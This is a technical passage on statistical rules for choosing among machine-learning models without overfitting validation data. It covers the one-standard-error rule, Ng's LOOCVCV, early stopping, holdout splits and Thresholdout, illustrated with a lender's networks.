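### The simplest candidate within one standard error

The one-standard-error rule gives up a little measured accuracy for a simpler model. It has three steps:

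1. Compute the cross-validation error of every candidate and find the lowest.
2. Estimate the standard error of that lowest figure as the standard deviation of its K fold errors divided by √K.
3. Choose the simplest candidate whose error is no more than one standard error above the lowest.

The one-standard-error rule chooses the smallest network whose cross-validation error is no more than one standard error above the lowest. Suppose networks with 10, 40 and 80 neurons have errors of 25.9%, 24.8% and 25.2%, and the standard error for the 40-neuron network is 1.4 points. The limit is 24.8 + 1.4 = 26.2%, so the rule chooses the 10-neuron network. This limit prevents the large losses of accuracy that Farias and colleagues saw when they gave network size the same weight as accuracy.

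The rule ignores differences within the limit, although a lower score is still some evidence of a worse model. If half of the variation in the scores is real, the 10-neuron network is probably about 0.55 points less accurate than the 40-neuron one. Choosing the smaller network would improve accuracy only if small networks tend to do better than their scores indicate. Otherwise, the lender gets a model that is easier to understand or cheaper to run.

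Simulations support this distinction. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule with the lasso, a linear method whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so a larger penalty gives a simpler model. The penalty with the lowest cross-validation error usually predicted better than the one the rule chose, and almost always did when the features had strong effects and there was little noise. The difference was small on real data, where the lowest-error penalty predicted better in 52–57% of random splits of a house-price dataset and 56–59% of splits of a genetic dataset with 120 rats and 200 gene measurements.

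The one-standard-error rule was usually better at finding the relevant features. When the simulated features were correlated mainly with their neighbours and the two rules chose different sets, it found exactly the right set more often, by as much as 95 percentage points. It lost this advantage when every feature was relevant, because there was nothing to remove. The choice of rule made no practical difference when all features were equally correlated with each other.

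*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* also found that the standard error estimated in step 2 ranged from less than a quarter of its true value to more than double, depending on the data, the method and the number of folds. Even with the common choice of ten folds, the estimate could be 40% too high or too low. So the limit may be far stricter or looser than the researcher intended.

Even with an accurate standard error, the rule can mislead because it uses the uncertainty of one model's score, while the choice depends on the difference between two scores from the same data. For two networks with about 75% accuracy on 100 loans, the standard error of each score is 4.3 points. If they give different answers on only four loans, the standard error of the difference is 2 points. The original rule would treat a 4-point gap as noise, although it is twice the standard error of the difference.

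*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) tested a version that allows for this correlation when choosing how many resonances, or peaks, to include in a fit to physics data. The original rule chose far too few. The modified rule picks the simplest model that isn't clearly different from the best one, and it came close to the true number, particularly at lower energies.

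In another simulation, from *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the original rule chose models half the size of those with the lowest error, which was like tuning the lasso with only 23% of the data. According to Schneider and colleagues, Dunias and colleagues (2024) found that the rule could make predicted probabilities badly wrong in medical datasets that were small or had few cases of the disease.

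The one-standard-error rule can also adjust the penalty in the wrong direction. *Ridge Regression* (2019) studied a linear method that shrinks all coefficients without removing any. Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 80% of the data, so it favours slightly too much shrinkage for a model trained on all of it. Multiplying the chosen penalty by 4/5 lowered the test error from 1.513 to 1.510 in one simulation and from 8.92 to 8.89 in another. The rule increases the penalty instead, and it did badly in the same simulations.

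The rule can also help a researcher who wants accurate coefficients rather than accurate predictions. *Choosing between AR(1) and VAR(1) models in typical psychological applications* compares two models of data collected repeatedly over time. AR models predict each variable from its own past, while VAR models use the past of every variable. VAR can predict slightly better even though its estimated coefficients are further from the truth. Preferring the simpler AR model helps in that case, but when the reverse holds, it is harmless at best.

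### Passing over the top scorer

Ng's 1997 paper, *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, proposes deliberately choosing a candidate with a higher validation error than the best one. The algorithm, called LOOCVCV, uses the validation data to decide how far down the ranking to go:

1. For several values of n, estimate the true error of a procedure that draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. Leave-one-out cross-validation does this by ranking the candidates without one validation example, then checking the winner on that example.
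2. Find the n with the lowest estimated error.
3. Convert that n into a percentile of the full ranking and choose the candidate there.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 networks, and the estimated error falls from 27% for a single random network to 24% for the best of 50, then rises to 24.6% for the best of all 1,000. The best of 50 random draws ranks about 20th on average in the full list (1,001/51), so the lender would pick roughly the 20th network.

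Passing over the top scorer can help when a group of candidates shares errors the others lack, for example when similar candidates happen to match the errors in the validation labels. Leave-one-out checks can reveal this, because candidates that do well on most validation examples by luck won't keep that advantage on the example left out. The earlier argument for picking the top scorer doesn't cover this case, because it assumed, among other things, that no such group exists.

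In Ng's experiments, which covered one kind of problem, LOOCVCV consistently beat choosing the model with the lowest validation error, even with reasonably large validation sets. According to Schneider and colleagues, those experiments used decision trees on artificial data, and the advantage depended on high noise. With less noise, LOOCVCV could be too cautious and do worse than simpler rules.

The formulas from the discussion of selection bias help explain the caution. With 1,000 independent candidates whose true accuracies vary by only 0.5 points, scored on 500 examples, taking the 20th-ranked candidate instead of the first loses about 0.2 points of true accuracy on average. If the true accuracies vary by 3 points and there are 5,000 examples, the loss is about 3.5 points, because the ranking is mostly right. A mistake in estimating n therefore lowers true accuracy much more when scores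 are accurate than when they are noisy.

The algorithm works only for measures that average over individual examples, such as accuracy, and not for ROC AUC, which compares pairs of examples. It also assumes that the candidates are independent draws from the same source, which is true of random search but not of Bayesian optimization or AI agents.

### Stopping the search early

A shorter search takes less computing and reduces how much the winner's score overestimates its true accuracy, but it may find a worse model. Suppose random search draws candidates whose true accuracies average 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and scores each on 500 examples. The winner of 1,000 candidates has an expected true accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 87.6% for the winner of 100. Stopping after 100 reduces the overestimate by about 0.9 points but gives the lender a less accurate network.

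Stopping the search early can improve the choice when later candidates are worse on average, have noisier scores, or have adapted to the validation set, as in Cawley and Talbot's long searches. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the researcher sees only the validation error, which keeps falling.

Makarova and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule for when to stop Bayesian optimization. After each step, the surrogate model gives an optimistic estimate of how much any untried setting could still improve the score. The search stops when this estimate is smaller than the standard deviation of the best candidate's cross-validation error. For example, if the best error is 24.8% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the most optimistic estimate for any other setting is 24.0%, the search stops because a gain of 0.8 points is too small to measure reliably.

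According to Schneider and colleagues, the stopping rule saved computing but slightly reduced final test performance. In an earlier version of the work, three kinds of model were tuned on 19 datasets, and the linear model's test performance often fell during long searches. When Schneider and colleagues tested the rule with five-fold cross-validation, overtuning was 24% smaller where it occurred, which they consider a modest effect. They give several possible reasons: cross-validation had already removed much of the problem, stopping can prevent the search from finding a better setting, and no unbiased estimate exists for the variance of a cross-validation score. Other stopping rules have also given inconsistent results.

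For a lender using random search, the simplest approach is to fix the number of candidates in advance according to the available computing time.

### Holding back a split for the final choice

The search doesn't use the separate holdout set. Whether that set improves the choice of model depends on how the search used the validation scores.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 examples beyond those used for training and fixed its list of 100 candidates in advance. The candidates' true accuracies again average 85% and vary by 1.5 points. The table compares three ways to use the examples, assuming independent errors.

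| Use of the 1,000 examples | Expected true accuracy of the chosen model | Amount by which its reported score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by the score on all 1,000 | 88.0% | 1.7 points |
| Choose on 500, measure the winner on the other 500 | 87.6% | 0 points |
| Shortlist ten on 500, choose among them on the other 500 | About 87.8% | About 2.0 points |

Pooling gives the best choice. If the search didn't adapt to the scores, all 1,000 examples are equally good evidence about every candidate, and ignoring half of them for part of the decision can't help on average. The second method loses 0.4 points of accuracy but gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's accuracy. The third method does neither, because the final ten candidates are compared on only 500 examples.

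Suppose adaptation during the search has raised one finalist's score on the first 500 examples by b points relative to another's, without making the model any better. Averaging over both sets halves this error to b/2 and is less noisy than using the second set, the holdout, alone. If the two finalists give different answers on 10% of examples, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2.0 squared points on one set of 500 and 1.0 on both sets together. The expected squared error is therefore b²/4 + 1.0 for the average and 2.0 for the holdout set alone. These are equal when b is 2 points, so the holdout set gives the better comparison only if adaptation has favoured one finalist by more than 2 points.

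Adaptation can easily exceed this limit when a search reuses a handful of examples, as in Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions. It may stay within the limit when the validation set is large and the candidates can't influence the scores. For example, choosing on AIRA2's untouched split made only a marginal difference.

Lévesque's study gives more direct evidence against a separate selection set. Nagler and colleagues report that holding one out in that study reduced overall performance because it left less data for the search. In the same study, randomly reshuffling the splits improved performance, particularly when each candidate had only one validation split.

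The program ML-Plan partly avoids this problem by working in two phases. It first searches using cross-validation on part of the training data, then reshuffles all the training data once and scores the best candidates again on it. The final choice therefore uses more data than the search did, but some of that data already influenced which candidates reached the second phase.

Another approach uses the test set both to choose the final model and to estimate its accuracy, then corrects the estimate. Westphal's *Simulation Study* describes a procedure that shortlists every model within one standard error of the best validation score, tests the whole shortlist, and keeps the model with the highest test accuracy. With 200 candidates, the shortlist typically contained eight or nine models. The procedure then lowers the winner's score to allow for the number of models tested and how similar their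 errors are. The corrected figure is more likely to be too low than too high. A lender can use this to compare several finalists without holding back a third set, but has to report a more cautious estimate of accuracy.

### Answering only when the scores disagree

A researcher who returns to the same holdout set after every change will gradually adapt to it. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits how much information leaks out each time. The researcher has one dataset to explore freely and a holdout set that only a program can read. For each model, the program

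1. scores the model on both sets
2. reports the score on the open set if the two are within a chosen threshold
3. otherwise reports the holdout score with a little random noise added

The program also adds noise to the threshold. With a threshold of 3 points, if a model scores 78% on the open set and 77% on the holdout set, the program reports 78%, and the researcher learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a model scores 84% and 77%, the program reports about 77%. The researcher learns that the higher score was misleading, but little about which holdout loans the model got wrong.

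Each disagreement reveals something new about the holdout set, so it uses up part of a fixed budget. Within that budget, theory guarantees that the reported scores stay close to the truth, even when the researcher uses earlier answers to design later models. Agreement uses very little of the budget, so a holdout set can check very many models if few of them overfit.

The method needs a large holdout set. If a model is 75% accurate, the difference between its scores on two sets of 100 loans has a standard error of 6.1 points, so it would exceed 3 points by chance about 62% of the time. Most checks would use some of the budget without revealing real overfitting. With 5,000 examples in each set, the standard error is 0.9 points and false alarms would be rare.

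The open set should also be a validation set when the candidates are flexible networks. Their training scores are usually much higher than their holdout scores, so the gap between the two would exceed the threshold for nearly every network.

Thresholdout protects the reported scores but doesn't directly improve the ranking of candidates. It can still prevent a bad choice by exposing a model that has adapted to the open set. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed the same year for competition leaderboards, is similar. It reports a new score only if the improvement over the previous best is statistically significant, so competitors can't build on tiny gains that may be due to luck.

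### Costs and effects

The table compares each rule with choosing the model with the top score on a single fixed validation split. The effects on the choice come from the experiments and calculations above, and several hold only for small tabular datasets.

| Rule | Data cost | Compute cost | Effect on the choice | Effect on the winner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More validation examples | New data, or fewer training examples | Small | Better, unless training suffers | Less inflated |
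| Five-fold cross-validation | None | 5 training runs per candidate | Better, especially with little data | Much less inflated |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | None | 25 training runs per candidate | Slightly better again | Least inflated of the resampling methods |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | None | None | Mixed | On a different scale from accuracy |
| Fresh split for each candidate | None | One retraining of the winner | Better with a single split and ROC AUC, usually worse with log loss on small samples | Much more inflated |
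| One-standard-error rule | None | Cross-validation | Simpler model, often slightly worse predictions, better at finding the relevant features | Usually less inflated, because the rule often passes over the top score |
| Ng's percentile rule | None | Extra calculations on the validation scores | Can be better with very noisy scores, worse with accurate ones | Less inflated, because the rule passes over the top score |
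| Stopping the search early | None | Saves training runs | Worse for random search, can help if the search adapts | Less inflated, because fewer candidates compete |
| Separate split for the final choice | The held-back examples | One more scoring per finalist | Worse unless the search adapted strongly | Honest for one finalist, inflated if several compete |
| Thresholdout | A large holdout set | Small | Little direct effect, but exposes overfitted candidates | Stays close to the truth under repeated use, within the budget |
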